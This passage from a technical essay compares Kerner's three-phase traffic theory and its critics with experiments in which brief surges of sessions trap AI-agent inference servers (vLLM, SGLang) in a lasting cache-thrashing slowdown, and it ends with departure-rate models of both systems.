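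The 2015 study meets part of this criticism. Daganzo and colleagues objected to the idea that traffic breaks down "without obvious reasons", and Kerner and colleagues have since identified waves in the traffic as a trigger. Kerner and colleagues also agree that breakdowns happen at bottlenecks. But their waves bring extra vehicles as well as lower speeds. On their map of the waves on 15 April 1996, the colour scale runs from 600 to 1,500 vehicles an hour above the moving average. A surge of that size could push a busy ramp past a fixed capacity, even if the traffic were not metastable.

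On 3 May 1995, the flow through a merge on the Queen Elizabeth Way in Toronto reached 6,970 vehicles an hour for 12.5 minutes as a queue began to form. For the rest of the rush hour, vehicles left the queue at an average of 6,470 an hour, about 7% fewer.

Suppose demand at this merge holds steady at 6,700 vehicles an hour. Once there is a queue, the merge passes only 6,470 vehicles an hour, so the queue grows by 230 vehicles every hour. If free flow can also carry 6,700 for a long time, the merge has two lasting states at the same demand. If it can carry that many only for a few minutes, the merge has a single capacity, which traffic briefly exceeds before the queue forms. Daganzo and colleagues took the second view, but added that whether some form of control could sustain the higher flow was an important research question.

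Hysteresis in a plot of flow against density does not prove that free flow can break down by itself. Daganzo and colleagues revived Gordon Newell's 1962 model, in which drivers keep different gaps when speeding up than when slowing down. Traffic in this model traces loops on the plot, and small disturbances inside a queue grow into complete stoppages, but free flow never breaks down by itself.

### What counts as a phase

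Another group of critics, around the physicist Dirk Helbing, accepts that traffic can be unstable but doubts that it has three phases. Schönhof and Helbing (2004), in *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their Implications for Traffic Modeling*, examined about 245 breakdowns over 165 days on 30 kilometres of the A5 and distinguished five kinds of congestion. In *Criticism of three-phase traffic theory*, Schönhof and Helbing (2009) described observations inconsistent with Kerner's theory from the same stretch of road on which he had developed it. Shui (2022), in *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow*, reports their objections that Kerner's classification is not well defined, is still only qualitative, and does not apply generally.

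One practical difficulty with the definitions is that a drifting patch of synchronized flow looks just like a wide moving jam. To tell them apart, an observer has to wait to see whether the pattern passes through the next bottleneck, as Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010) point out in *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*.

Kerner's collaborators Rehborn, Klenov and Palmer (2010) work around this problem in *Common Traffic Congestion Features studied in USA, UK, and Germany*, which describes software that tracks congestion as it happens. The software labels slow traffic as synchronized flow when the flow rate is high and as a wide moving jam when it is low. They call this an approximation, because Kerner's definitions can be applied only after the whole pattern is known.

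The word "phase" is also ambiguous. In physics it usually refers to states such as ice and water in a large, uniform, closed system, and a motorway with ramps is none of these. Wagner and Nagel (2007), in *Comparing traffic flow models with different number of "phases"*, note that traffic researchers often use "phase" to mean only "regime". A model with two phases has at least three regimes (free traffic, jammed traffic and a mixture), so researchers can agree about what a model does but count its phases differently.

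Kerner's side has gathered more evidence that the theory applies generally. Rehborn and colleagues studied about a year of data from the M42 near Birmingham and about a month from Interstate 5 near Portland, Oregon, and report the same two kinds of congestion as in Germany. This supports the classification but does not show how large a disturbance has to be to cause a breakdown.

### Two-phase models that reproduce the same patterns

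The technical side of the dispute concerns the fundamental diagram, a curve that assigns one flow rate to each density in steady traffic. Two-phase models have such a curve because their drivers settle at one particular gap for each speed. In the intelligent driver model, which Treiber and colleagues used, the steady gap is

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

where v is the speed, v₀ the speed that drivers would choose on an empty road, T the time gap they aim for, and s₀ the gap between stationary cars. With the settings in the 2010 paper (120 km/h, 1 second and 2 metres), the steady gap at 60 km/h is about 19 metres. In Kerner's 2023 model, drivers at that speed accept any gap from 17 to 50 metres. For cars 6 metres long, a lane moving steadily at 60 km/h could therefore hold anything from 18 to 44 vehicles per kilometre, and no single curve can represent that.

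Kerner (2002), in *Three-Phase Traffic Theory and Highway Capacity*, argued that measured curves of flow against density do not support the two-phase view. These curves average over traffic patterns that keep changing as they pass a detector, so the curves provide little information about steady traffic. He regarded a single curve for steady traffic as only a hypothesis.

Treiber and colleagues asked which traffic patterns each kind of model can produce. Kerner had claimed that only his theory could account for several patterns, including a widening region of fairly uniform synchronized flow behind a weak bottleneck and the "general pattern", in which small disturbances grow into wide moving jams as they travel upstream. Treiber and colleagues produced the widening region and the growing disturbances with ordinary two-phase models by changing the settings.

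The important change to the intelligent driver model was raising the maximum acceleration to 1.2 m/s², which made traffic at the road's maximum flow metastable. With the original settings, even a tiny disturbance would have grown. If everything else is unchanged, the widening region disappears when the maximum acceleration is below 0.93 m/s², and the model produces only uniform traffic when it is above 1.3 m/s².

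The adjusted model also has a critical disturbance. At several combinations of main-road and ramp demand, merging cars did not disturb traffic enough to end free flow. Congestion formed and stayed only after Treiber and colleagues sent in a moving jam from downstream. Kerner would call this an induced breakdown.

They described the trigger on real roads much as Kerner did five years later. Citing earlier field studies, they wrote that when lorries overtake each other, a platoon of vehicles can grow behind them and still move smoothly. When the platoon nears a ramp, cars changing lanes there can disturb it enough to cause a breakdown. These critics therefore agree with Kerner on metastable free flow and the need for a trigger.

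Treiber and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, starting from Kerner and Klenov's three-phase model. They set the ratio between the longest and shortest steady gaps at a given speed to 1, which leaves a single gap for each speed and restores the fundamental diagram. The model still produced very similar patterns. They concluded that there was no benefit in allowing a range of gaps, especially as Kerner and Klenov's model has 19 update rules and the intelligent driver model has only five parameters. They acknowledged, however, that the frequency of stop-and-go oscillations in the three-phase model is often closer to the observed frequency.

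*Microscopic driving theory with non-hypothetical congested steady state* (2013) lists several other models that have a fundamental diagram and can still reproduce the findings of three-phase theory. One group of them, from 2006, is by Kerner and Klenov themselves.

### Kerner's replies

Kerner (2010), in *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*, answered Helbing's group on three points. The main one is his usual objection to overreaction models, that they turn free flow directly into wide moving jams. This objection is strong against the models' older settings but weaker against the adjusted ones, which can produce congestion that stays at the bottleneck without any jams.

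Another reply concerns the "boomerang effect", in which a small disturbance drifts downstream, grows, and returns upstream as a jam. Schönhof and Helbing had reported it on a stretch without ramps and taken it as a sign that free flow itself was unstable. Kerner and Klenov reanalyzed the same data and found that the disturbance had started at an off-ramp. It first became a moving patch of synchronized flow, and only later a wide moving jam. The same records could support either reading, depending on what an analyst counts as a bottleneck.

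The third reply is about dense, uniform, slow traffic, which some two-phase models predict behind a severe bottleneck such as an accident. Kerner argues that such traffic cannot be real because it would change the speed of jams passing through it. The downstream front of a jam moves at a speed equal to the change in flow across the front divided by the change in density. Take a jam of stationary vehicles, with 140 per kilometre in each lane. If drivers leave it for free traffic with 1,800 vehicles an hour and 20 per kilometre, the front moves upstream at 1,800/120 = 15 km/h. If they leave it for dense traffic with 600 vehicles an hour and 80 per kilometre, the front moves at 600/60 = 10 km/h. Kerner maintains that real jams keep the same speed whatever the traffic downstream.

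This reply works against only some two-phase models. In the intelligent driver model, dense uniform traffic can exist only if s₀ is smaller than aT², where a is the maximum acceleration. With the settings of Treiber and colleagues, s₀ is 2 metres and aT² is 1.2 metres, so dense uniform traffic does not occur. Kerner's own theory allows a dense form of synchronized flow at severe bottlenecks, but he concedes that nobody has found it in measured data.

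Shui wrote in 2022 that the debate between the two theories had reached no final conclusion. *Revisiting Classical Two-phase and Kerner Three-phase Traffic Flow Theories* applied methods from both to 2014 detector data from two Tokyo expressways and records of 620 crashes. The two-phase curves fitted the traffic less well in the minutes before a crash than in normal conditions. Wide moving jams also travelled upstream faster before crashes, and their speeds varied more. The study was about predicting crashes and did not examine whether free flow is metastable.

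### What a comparison with AI systems needs from the theory

Much of the dispute is about how to describe traffic that is already congested, such as whether synchronized flow is a separate phase and whether drivers in it accept a range of gaps. These questions don't affect the comparison with servers, which have no equivalent of a jam that travels through bottlenecks. The comparison doesn't depend on overacceleration either.

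The comparison with AI failures needs metastability and a critical disturbance. Both Kerner's models and the two-phase models of Treiber and colleagues have these features, so the comparison doesn't depend on Kerner being right about the third phase.

The most serious objection from traffic research comes from Daganzo and colleagues, who hold that free flow above the queue's discharge rate does not last. Field data are poorly suited to testing this, because nobody can replay the same morning on the same road without the disturbance. On a server, an experimenter can replay the same workload with the disturbance removed.

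## How a short surge traps a server that runs AI agents

Three research groups have run this experiment on servers for AI agents, and all reported their results in November 2026. Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, carried out the largest set of matched runs, while Lu and colleagues and Huang and Liu traced in more detail how the collapse begins. In each study, a few minutes of extra tasks could leave a server slow for the rest of the run, even though it handled the same load comfortably in runs without those tasks.

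### The feedback loop

In Huang and Liu's main experiment, new sessions arrived at an average rate of 0.035 per second, or about two a minute. Each session made 25 calls to the model and spent an average of 5 seconds on tools between calls. In steady conditions, the average number of sessions open at once equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each session lasts, so

open sessions = 0.035 × 25 × (5 + R)

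where R is the average time in seconds that the server takes to answer a call. When R is 4 seconds, about 8 sessions are open. When R is 16 seconds, about 18 are open, which is as many as the cache can hold.

Beyond that point, the server discards the contexts of sessions still in progress, often while their tools are running. When one of these sessions sends its next call, the server has to process the whole conversation again. Other calls wait behind this extra work, so R rises, more sessions are open at once, and the server discards more contexts.

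Two things strengthen the loop. Each call lengthens the conversation, so a cache miss takes more computation the longer the session has been running. On Huang and Liu's server, calls in progress also share memory with the cache, so a busier server has less room for the contexts of sessions waiting for tools.

Huang and Liu tracked the working set minute by minute in one pair of runs, one with a burst and one without. Before the burst, the working set was about 0.6 times the size of the cache. The burst lasted from minute 15 to minute 20, and by minute 25 the working set was 1.4 times the size of the cache. The server's processing of uncached tokens rose from about 1,100 a second to about 6,400, and at the end of the run the working set was 4.8 times the size of the cache. In the run without a burst, that ratio never rose above 0.83. The software does not record each deletion, so Huang and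 Liu infer from these figures that the server was discarding contexts between calls.

The loop resembles the one in Kerner's theory, where slow traffic is dense and so leaves drivers few gaps in which to speed up. On the server, slow calls crowd the cache, which keeps calls slow.

### A surge on SGLang

Lu and colleagues tested SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. They used two GPUs (the processors that AI models run on), one to read prompts and store them in the prefix cache, and the other to write the replies. The workload came from 216 recorded agent sessions on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The median prompt was 25,600 tokens long, and the median reply was 160 tokens.

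New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute. Without a surge, the GPU that processed prompts ran at about a twelfth of its capacity. The median time to first token, the wait between sending a call and receiving the first piece of the reply, was about 0.2 seconds.

Lu and colleagues then raised the arrival rate for ten minutes. The server recovered within twenty minutes after a 33% increase, but after a 100% increase it kept deteriorating even when arrivals had returned to 3.3 a minute. The median time to first token reached about 60 seconds, and the hit ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.27.

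By then the first GPU was processing 28,000 to 35,000 uncached tokens a second, about as fast as it could, compared with 2,500 before the surge. The second GPU had also become a bottleneck, because SGLang reserves memory there for each reply before the first GPU starts on the prompt. This memory was 97% full, although the second GPU was writing only half as many replies at a time as in the run without a surge. Calls still waiting for the first GPU held two thirds of the memory, and new calls waited 25 seconds to reserve any.

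Lu and colleagues measure the surge's effect on goodput, the number of sessions per hour that the server completes at an acceptable speed. A session counts if it takes at most four times as long as it would on an idle server and the server writes at least 95% of the reply tokens within a set time limit. For sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge, goodput was 17 an hour, compared with 138 in the run without a surge.

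Raw output fell by much less than this 88%. After the surge, the server still completed 80% as many calls as in the undisturbed run. But sessions took 1.8 to 6.1 times as long, and goodput excludes sessions that miss the speed limit.

To find out what kept the server slow, Lu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a different burst. For ten minutes, they added short sessions at four times the base rate. A healthy server would finish each of these sessions within five minutes. When the burst ended at minute 25, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, they ended those 65 sessions immediately, and normal service returned within two minutes.

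In a second run they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. The hit ratio rose briefly when the last one ended, but ordinary sessions kept accumulating. By minute 90 there were 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as in a run without a burst. Unlike the backlog from plain overload, this one was still growing long after the last burst session had ended, so the degraded state outlasted both the burst and the work it left behind.

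Valse and Jannesari point out that these hardware results appear to come from single runs. When Lu and colleagues raised arrivals fivefold for twenty minutes on a machine with four newer GPUs, they also saw the collapse in four set-ups. The server completed only 28% to 54% of the sessions. One set-up used software-engineering tasks with a median prompt of 83,000 tokens, so the effect is not limited to short conversations.

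### Matched runs with and without a burst

Huang and Liu repeated the comparison in 12 pairs of runs, enough to rule out a lucky result. They used vLLM, another open-source program for running models, with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The load was about 70% of what the server could handle with a working cache. Both runs in each pair received the same base sessions at the same moments for 90 minutes. One run also received an average of about 16 extra sessions over five minutes, at 1.5 times the base rate.

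In 9 of the 12 pairs, only the run with the burst degraded and stayed degraded. Both runs degraded in two pairs, and neither did in one. If the burst made no difference, the chance that all nine pairs with different outcomes would differ in the same direction is about 1 in 256.

Every run ended either healthy, with a cache hit ratio of 0.95 and 5 to 9 sessions open, or degraded, with a hit ratio of 0.10 to 0.13 and 109 to 175 sessions open. In the degraded runs, almost all the remaining hits came from the opening instructions that all sessions shared, so the cache saved almost none of the work specific to a session.

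Huang and Liu tried the same comparison on other set-ups, with the following results.

| Set-up | Burst | Runs that collapsed with the burst | Runs that collapsed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Qwen3-8B | +150% for 5 minutes | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| vLLM, Qwen3-8B, with a further cache in main memory | +150% for 5 minutes | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| SGLang, Qwen3-8B | +150% for 5 minutes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
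| vLLM, Qwen3-32B | +100% for 4 minutes | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The extra cache in main memory held about 900,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the main cache. It delayed the collapse from about minute 20 to minute 40 or later, but the growing number of sessions eventually outgrew it too.

The larger model, Qwen3-32B, gives weaker evidence because some of its collapses may have been ordinary overload. Its sessions were more realistic, since they copied the lengths and timings of real software agents, but one longer run without a burst also collapsed after about 55 minutes. In later experiments at the same load, about 1.5 sessions arrived each minute, while the server completed only 0.7 to 1.3 per minute even after its cache had recovered.

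Valse and Jannesari used a much larger burst, with 200 sessions arriving within one minute. They tested five set-ups that differed in software, model, GPU or cache size, each at two loads and with three sequences of arrivals. In all 30 runs with the burst, the server was still getting no cache hits two hours later. They count a hit only when the cache holds more than half of a prompt. All 30 matching runs without the burst stayed healthy. The 30 runs are not fully independent, because they reuse the same three random sequences of arrivals.

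Valse and Jannesari had also set a stricter rule in advance, which required the backlog to grow at a minimum pace. Only 23 of the 30 runs met it. In the other seven, the cache was just as useless but the backlog grew more slowly, stayed level or shrank slightly, mostly because fewer sessions than average happened to arrive.

These results are good evidence for two lasting states at the same load, which was the most demanding of the five tests for a breakdown like Kerner's. The cache makes the second state possible. When Huang and Liu switched it off, the backlog from a burst drained away. With the burst scaled down in proportion to the lower load, all four pairs of runs without a cache ended with the same backlog of no more than five sessions. With the cache on, and open sessions limited so that the working set fit in it, none of ten runs collapsed.

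The order in which a server handles calls partly determines how long the degraded state lasts. Valse and Jannesari observed 50 trapped runs on servers that handled calls in order of arrival. None recovered by itself in a total of about 100 hours. When the servers instead prioritized calls with the most cached context, 4 of 9 trapped runs recovered.

### Bursts that the server absorbed

A metastable server should absorb small disturbances. When Huang and Liu doubled arrivals for two minutes, SGLang recovered in all four runs. In two of them, the cache hit ratio fell below 0.3 for about a minute and then recovered. So a server can briefly lose most of the cache's benefit without getting trapped. Bursts of 5 or 10 minutes, with a larger increase in arrivals, caused a lasting collapse in all six runs. On vLLM, even the two-minute burst did so in 4 of 10 runs.

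In the paired vLLM runs, bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse, while one of 17 did not. Huang and Liu conclude that the outcome depends on the sessions already open when the burst arrives, as well as on the burst's size. For example, sessions near their end have long contexts and take up more of the cache, although they will soon leave. The A5 breakdown likewise depended on both the passing wave and the slowdown already present at the merge.

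Valse and Jannesari came closer to measuring a critical disturbance because, for each of three arrival sequences, they kept the background the same and changed only the size of the burst. At the load they used, a healthy server had about 11 sessions open.

| Extra sessions within one minute | Runs that stayed trapped |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 3 |
| 40 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 1 of 3 |
| 60 | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | 3 of 3 |

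Each arrival sequence had a single threshold burst size above which the server collapsed instead of recovering. This threshold was between 40 and 50 extra sessions for one sequence and between 50 and 60 for the other two. In the collapsed runs with bursts of 50 and 60 sessions, the burst sessions had all finished more than an hour before the end of the run, but the base sessions still found nothing useful in the cache.

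Three runs at each burst size are too few to locate the threshold precisely. But this is stronger evidence than Kerner and colleagues could obtain on the road, because Valse and Jannesari chose the size of each burst before observing the outcome.

The threshold of 40 to 60 sessions is not directly comparable with the 11 and 13 that were enough in Huang and Liu's experiment, because the two servers had different models, hardware and loads. Valse and Jannesari's sessions also began with shorter prompts and made fewer calls on average, so each took up less of the cache.

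### Surge size and base load

The critical disturbance should also shrink as the load rises. Most of the evidence for this comes from a simulator that Lu and colleagues built and calibrated against their real servers. They varied the base load and added ten-minute surges of +25% to +300%, then recorded how often the server was still slow at the end of the run.

They expressed the load as a share of the rate that would overload the server without a surge. On a simulated server with one GPU for reading prompts, three for writing replies and extra cache in main memory, a +300% surge caused lasting trouble when the load was half the overload rate. As the load approached the overload rate, a +50% surge was enough. On a simpler server with one GPU for each job and no extra cache, a +25% surge was enough.

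In separate simulations at half the overload rate, a +100% surge had no lasting effect, but a +300% surge could trap the server.

Surges could still trap a server with newer GPUs and more memory, but only at a higher load. On a simulated server with the same one-to-three arrangement, the lowest load at which a +300% surge caused a trap rose from 3.5 to 5.5 sessions a minute. Across all the GPUs and extra cache sizes that Lu and colleagues simulated, that load was between 46% and 70% of the overload rate.

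The map has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues counted a simulated run as a failure if the median time to first token was above 10 seconds at any point in the last half hour, which does not distinguish a true trap from a backlog that is draining slowly. The simulator is also approximate, and its goodput differed from that of the newer real servers by about 9% on average and by 32% in one run.

Lu and colleagues checked whether such surges happen in practice by examining two records of arrivals at Bailian, a cloud service run by Alibaba. They removed sessions until the arrival rate suited a single server. In the remaining traffic, the arrival rate during the busiest ten minutes was 16% to 49% above the hourly average. Peaks of this size could trap a simulated server that was already close to overload, but they are far smaller than the surges needed to trap one at half load.

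Some of that variation would occur by chance on any small server. At 3.3 sessions a minute, an average of 33 arrive in ten minutes. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 5.7, or 17% of the average. A ten-minute period with a third more sessions than usual would then occur every few hours, but one with twice as many almost never would. If a large service spread its sessions over many servers, its total would vary by a smaller percentage, though each server could still by chance receive many sessions close together.

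None of the three groups measured on real hardware how the critical burst changes with load. Valse and Jannesari came closest, by slowing the server's tools for 15 minutes. At a lower load, adding 30 seconds to every tool call trapped one of three runs. At a load about a fifth higher, adding 15 seconds also trapped one of three. This fits the theory that a smaller disturbance is enough at higher load, but two collapses are too few to rely on.

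### Collapse without a surge

The tool experiments also show that a server can collapse without any extra demand. Slow tools keep sessions open longer, so the working set grows even though new sessions arrive at the usual rate. When Valse and Jannesari added 30 seconds to every tool call for half an hour, all three runs stayed trapped after the tools returned to normal speed. When they added 10 seconds for 15 minutes, all three runs recovered.

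Losing the cache's contents is another possible trigger. Huang and Liu emptied vLLM's cache and interrupted the calls in progress, as a restart or a model update would. One of five runs stayed degraded, the one in which the most new sessions arrived while the server was rebuilding its cache. SGLang does not empty its cache while calls are in progress, so Huang and Liu had to retry for up to 19 seconds. Once the cache was emptied, the server recovered in all three runs.

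The two vLLM runs that collapsed without any intervention are the closest parallel to spontaneous breakdown on a motorway. They stayed healthy for 25 and 30 minutes, then ordinary randomness in arrivals and tool times caused them to degrade permanently. At that load, 16 extra sessions would almost never arrive within five minutes by chance. A more likely cause is a smaller cluster of sessions that lasts longer or arrives when many long sessions are already open.

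If these collapses are spontaneous breakdowns in Kerner's sense, they should become more common as the load rises. The runs with Qwen3-32B seem to fit this pattern. Without a burst, the server collapsed after about 55 minutes at 0.025 sessions per second, after 25 to 35 minutes at 0.03, and after about 15 minutes at 0.035. But it probably could not have kept up with even the lowest of these rates in the long run. Ordinary overload would also cause earlier failures at higher loads, so these runs are consistent with either explanation.

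Predictions of how often chance alone would cause a collapse are also uncertain. Huang and Liu calculated the risk from random arrivals and overestimated it by a factor of about ten. For their main set-up, Valse and Jannesari estimate that a run of almost two and a half hours has about a 0.5% risk of collapse at the lower of their two loads and 5% at the higher. None of their 30 runs without a burst collapsed, which is consistent with such small risks but cannot confirm them. Confirming that the risk rises with load would take hundreds of long runs at several loads, all low enough to exclude ordinary overload.

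### How closely the experiments resemble real services

All the evidence comes from small test servers with one to four GPUs. Huang and Liu mostly used artificial sessions made of random tokens, as did Valse and Jannesari. Lu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, so the agent's steps and tool times were fixed in advance. In real use, people may give up on a slow task, which would lighten the load, or software may retry a failed call, which would add to it. A large service can also add servers or move sessions between them.

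Real conversations are much longer than most of those in the experiments. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. In a typical call, about 119,000 tokens came from the cache and only 875 were new. If such a call missed the cache, the server would process about 137 times as many tokens. In Huang and Liu's main set-up, the ratio is about 17 for a call in the middle of a session.

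Huang and Liu's cache of 400,000 tokens would hold only three conversations of that length, so a server with the same memory would probably be more fragile with real users. Commercial services may have far more cache per session, but they do not publish enough detail to tell.

The overall hit ratio in the developers' sessions was 95.7%, close to that of the healthy servers in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that most misses happened when a person took so long to read a reply and write the next request that the service had already discarded the conversation. Such misses do not indicate that too many sessions are competing for the cache.

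Companies do treat a falling hit ratio as a serious problem. In a post, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code engineer as saying that the team monitors the ratio and declares an incident when it is too low. But a faulty update can also lower the ratio, so to identify a trap, an operator would need a case in which arrivals, tool times and the software had all returned to normal while the hit ratio stayed low and sessions kept accumulating. None of the three groups had records from a commercial service to search for such a case.

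## The balance of arrivals and departures in both systems

Counting what enters and what leaves is one way to compare a motorway merge with an agent server. The number of vehicles or sessions inside grows when they arrive faster than they depart and shrinks when they depart faster. Kerner and Klenov published a model of this kind for an on-ramp in 2005, and Lu and colleagues built one for agent sessions in 2026. In both models, the critical disturbance is the distance between two points on a curve.

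### Why a trap needs falling departures

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) show that an ordinary queue has no metastable state. They use the example of a server that can handle 10 requests a second while 9.5 arrive. However long the queue is, it shrinks by about one request every two seconds, so the time it takes to drain after a surge is proportional to its length.

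In the model, users can resend a request up to three times if no answer comes within nine seconds. Once about 65 requests are waiting, enough of them time out that the repeats lengthen the queue further. In a simulated run, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5 a second. Ten minutes later the queue had still not emptied, and although the server was working as fast as before, almost none of its work was useful.

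Let D(N) be the departure rate when N vehicles or sessions are in the system. In the plain queue, D(N) rises to a maximum as N grows and stays there, but in a system with a trap it rises to a peak and then falls. A steady arrival rate somewhat below that peak therefore equals D(N) at two values of N.

The system is stable at the smaller value of N, because a few extra arrivals raise departures above arrivals and N returns to where it was. At the larger value, a few extra arrivals push departures below arrivals and N keeps growing, so this value is a tipping point. The gap between the two values is the critical disturbance. As the arrival rate rises, the two values move closer together until they meet at the peak, so a smaller disturbance is enough to make a busier system break down.

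Near the peak, the size of the gap follows from the fact that any smooth peak looks like a parabola from close up. If

D(N) ≈ D_max − k(N − N*)²

where N* is the position of the peak and k measures how sharply it curves, then departures equal an arrival rate λ at N* ± √((D_max − λ)/k). The critical disturbance is twice that square root, so it halves when the remaining margin D_max − λ falls to a quarter. Kerner and Klenov derive this for the on-ramp, but the algebra holds for any departure curve with a smooth peak.

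### A slow cluster at an on-ramp

In *Probabilistic Breakdown Phenomenon at On-Ramp Bottlenecks in Three-Phase Traffic Theory*, Kerner and Klenov count the vehicles in the slow zone beside an on-ramp. Vehicles join this cluster at a rate q, the combined flow from the main road and the ramp. They leave it at a rate w(N) that depends on N, the number of vehicles in the cluster.

When few vehicles are in the zone, each gets through quickly, so w rises with N. As the zone fills, drivers slow each other down, and beyond a certain point w falls as N increases. In synchronized flow, where traffic is denser still, w rises with N again, so the curve is shaped like a slanted letter N.

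The cluster is always there, even in free flow, because merging cars keep slowing the cars on the main road. Kerner and Klenov present this as the main difference between their model and an earlier one by Kühne, Mahnke and colleagues. In the earlier model, the road at the ramp starts without a cluster, and one vehicle has to slow down at random before a cluster can grow. The predicted rate of breakdown is then proportional to the flow from the ramp, which Kerner and Klenov consider unrealistic when few cars use the ramp and the main road is full. The permanent cluster also makes the ramp different from supercooled water, where a crystal has to grow from nothing. In this respect the ramp resembles a healthy server, which always has some sessions open.

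Kerner and Klenov illustrate the model with a formula:

w(N) = N × [a / (1 + (N/N₀)⁴) + b]

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which each vehicle leaves the zone. With 100 vehicles an hour joining from the ramp, their settings give a = 195 per hour, b = 40 per hour and N₀ = 20.1 vehicles. A vehicle in a nearly empty zone leaves in about 15 seconds. In a very full zone, the first term in the brackets is almost zero, and a vehicle takes up to 90 seconds to leave.

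With these settings, w peaks at 2,883 vehicles an hour when about 17 vehicles are in the zone, and falls to a minimum of 2,066 when there are about 38. Free flow is therefore metastable between 2,066 and 2,883 vehicles an hour. Increasing the ramp traffic from 100 to 600 vehicles an hour lowers the maximum capacity to 2,779 but barely changes the minimum, which becomes 2,060.

At 2,200 vehicles an hour, departures equal arrivals at three cluster sizes, about 10, 30 and 48 vehicles. The smallest is ordinary free flow and the largest is synchronized flow. The same number of vehicles gets through per hour at all three sizes, but a driver needs 16 seconds to cross the zone in the smallest cluster, 49 in the middle one and 78 in the largest. The middle size is the tipping point, so about 20 vehicles more than in free flow are enough to cause a breakdown.

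Kerner and Klenov chose this formula to match the shape that their simulations of individual vehicles suggested. They did not fit it to measurements from a particular road, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how large a disturbance a real ramp can withstand.

### How long free flow lasts

Vehicles join and leave one at a time and at irregular intervals, so the cluster's size fluctuates. Sooner or later, chance alone will carry it past the tipping point. Writing N₁ for the size of the cluster in free flow and N₂ for the tipping point, Kerner and Klenov find that the mean waiting time is

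T = C exp(ΔΦ)

where

ΔΦ = the sum of ln(w(n)/q) for every whole number n above N₁ and up to N₂

C = 2π / √(w′(N₁) × |w′(N₂)|)

and w′ is the slope of the departure curve.

ΔΦ measures how strongly the odds are against the climb from N₁ to N₂. Between those two sizes, vehicles leave faster than they arrive. At 17 vehicles, for example, w is 2,882 an hour and q is 2,200, so the next change is a departure 57% of the time and an arrival 43% of the time. A climb of about 20 steps against such odds is rare. The product of the ratios w/q over all the steps is exp(ΔΦ), which is about 25 at this flow rate.

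C is a time that reflects how quickly the cluster responds to a change in its size. It is shorter when the departure curve is steeper at N₁ and N₂.

ΔΦ plays the same role as the energy barrier in freezing water, but it depends only on how fast vehicles arrive and leave. Kerner and Klenov write at one point that the waiting time falls as the barrier grows, but this is a mistake, since it rises in their formula and in the rest of their argument.

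The table shows the formula's results for three flow rates, with 100 vehicles an hour coming from the ramp. The last column is based on the assumption that a breakdown is equally likely at every moment.

| Flow rate (vehicles an hour) | Extra vehicles needed | ΔΦ | C | Mean wait | Chance of breakdown in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 20 | 3.2 | 4.5 minutes | 1.9 hours | 12% |
| 2,300 | 17 | 2.4 | 4.0 minutes | 44 minutes | 29% |
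| 2,400 | 15 | 1.7 | 3.8 minutes | 21 minutes | 51% |

A 9% rise in traffic cuts the mean wait before breakdown to less than a fifth of its original length. The critical disturbance shrinks by only a quarter, but the wait depends on it exponentially. The formula is an approximation for high barriers, so the last row is the least accurate.

The curve that Kerner and colleagues fitted to the A5 on-ramp in 2015 is less steep. A 9% rise in flow from 6,000 vehicles an hour raises the chance of breakdown within 15 minutes from 15% to 36%. A measured curve is likely to be flatter because weather and the share of lorries change from day to day, and each change shifts the whole curve.

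### Open sessions on a server

Lu and colleagues' counterpart is a "fluid" model, which treats the number of open sessions as a smooth quantity, like water in a tank, and leaves out chance. In the notation used above, Lu and colleagues write

dN/dt = λ − D(N)

where λ is the rate at which new sessions arrive. D(N) is the rate at which the server completes calls, divided by the average number of calls in a session.

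When few sessions are open, the sessions themselves limit the departure rate, since an agent sends its next call only after it has received the last reply and its tool has finished. Departures then rise in proportion to the number of open sessions, N. As more sessions open, the prefix cache begins to fail, and how fast the server can read prompts may become the limit. Memory for writing replies sets another limit. If the server reaches the prompt-reading limit first, departures peak and then fall towards a low rate that Lu and colleagues call D_low.

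By a rough calculation, the limit on reading prompts for the server in their surge experiment falls from about 44 sessions a minute at a hit ratio of 0.95 to 3.0 at a hit ratio of 0.27. New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, so the healthy server had more than ten times the speed it needed, while the collapsed one was slightly too slow. The workload had 7,108 calls in 216 sessions, or about 33 per session, with a median prompt of 25,600 tokens. Each call therefore left about 1,300 uncached tokens to read at the higher hit ratio and about 18,700 at the lower, and the server could read about 31,000 a second.

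This estimate uses the median prompt length, but it should use the mean. Long prompts raise the mean above the median, so the true limit after the collapse was probably lower than estimated. The measurements also suggest a lower limit, since the collapsed server completed 80% as many calls as the undisturbed one, equivalent to about 2.6 sessions a minute.

The same data show roughly where the curve is steep. The hit ratio fell sharply once the working set was about 1.9 times the size of the cache, which held 1.09 million tokens. At 25,600 tokens per session, a working set of that size is about 80 open sessions. The runs began with 42 open sessions and had about 110 by the end of the burst of short sessions.

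Lu and colleagues built their departure curve from hit ratios measured on real hardware, so it has a firmer basis than Kerner and Klenov's example formula. But they plotted the curve and its two crossings for a simulated server. Valse and Jannesari's experiment, in which the outcome switched between 40 and 60 extra sessions, is still the closest thing to a measured tipping point.

### Which servers have a trap

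Departures fall only if the cache fails before something else limits the server. Lu and colleagues turn this into a condition on memory. Let C be the size of the prefix cache, M the memory for writing replies, c the average context of a session, and f the share of open sessions that the server is working on at a given moment, as opposed to those running tools. The cache fails at about 1.9C/c open sessions, and the reply memory fills up at about M/(fc). The cache fails first if

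C < M / (2f)

with 1.9 rounded to 2.

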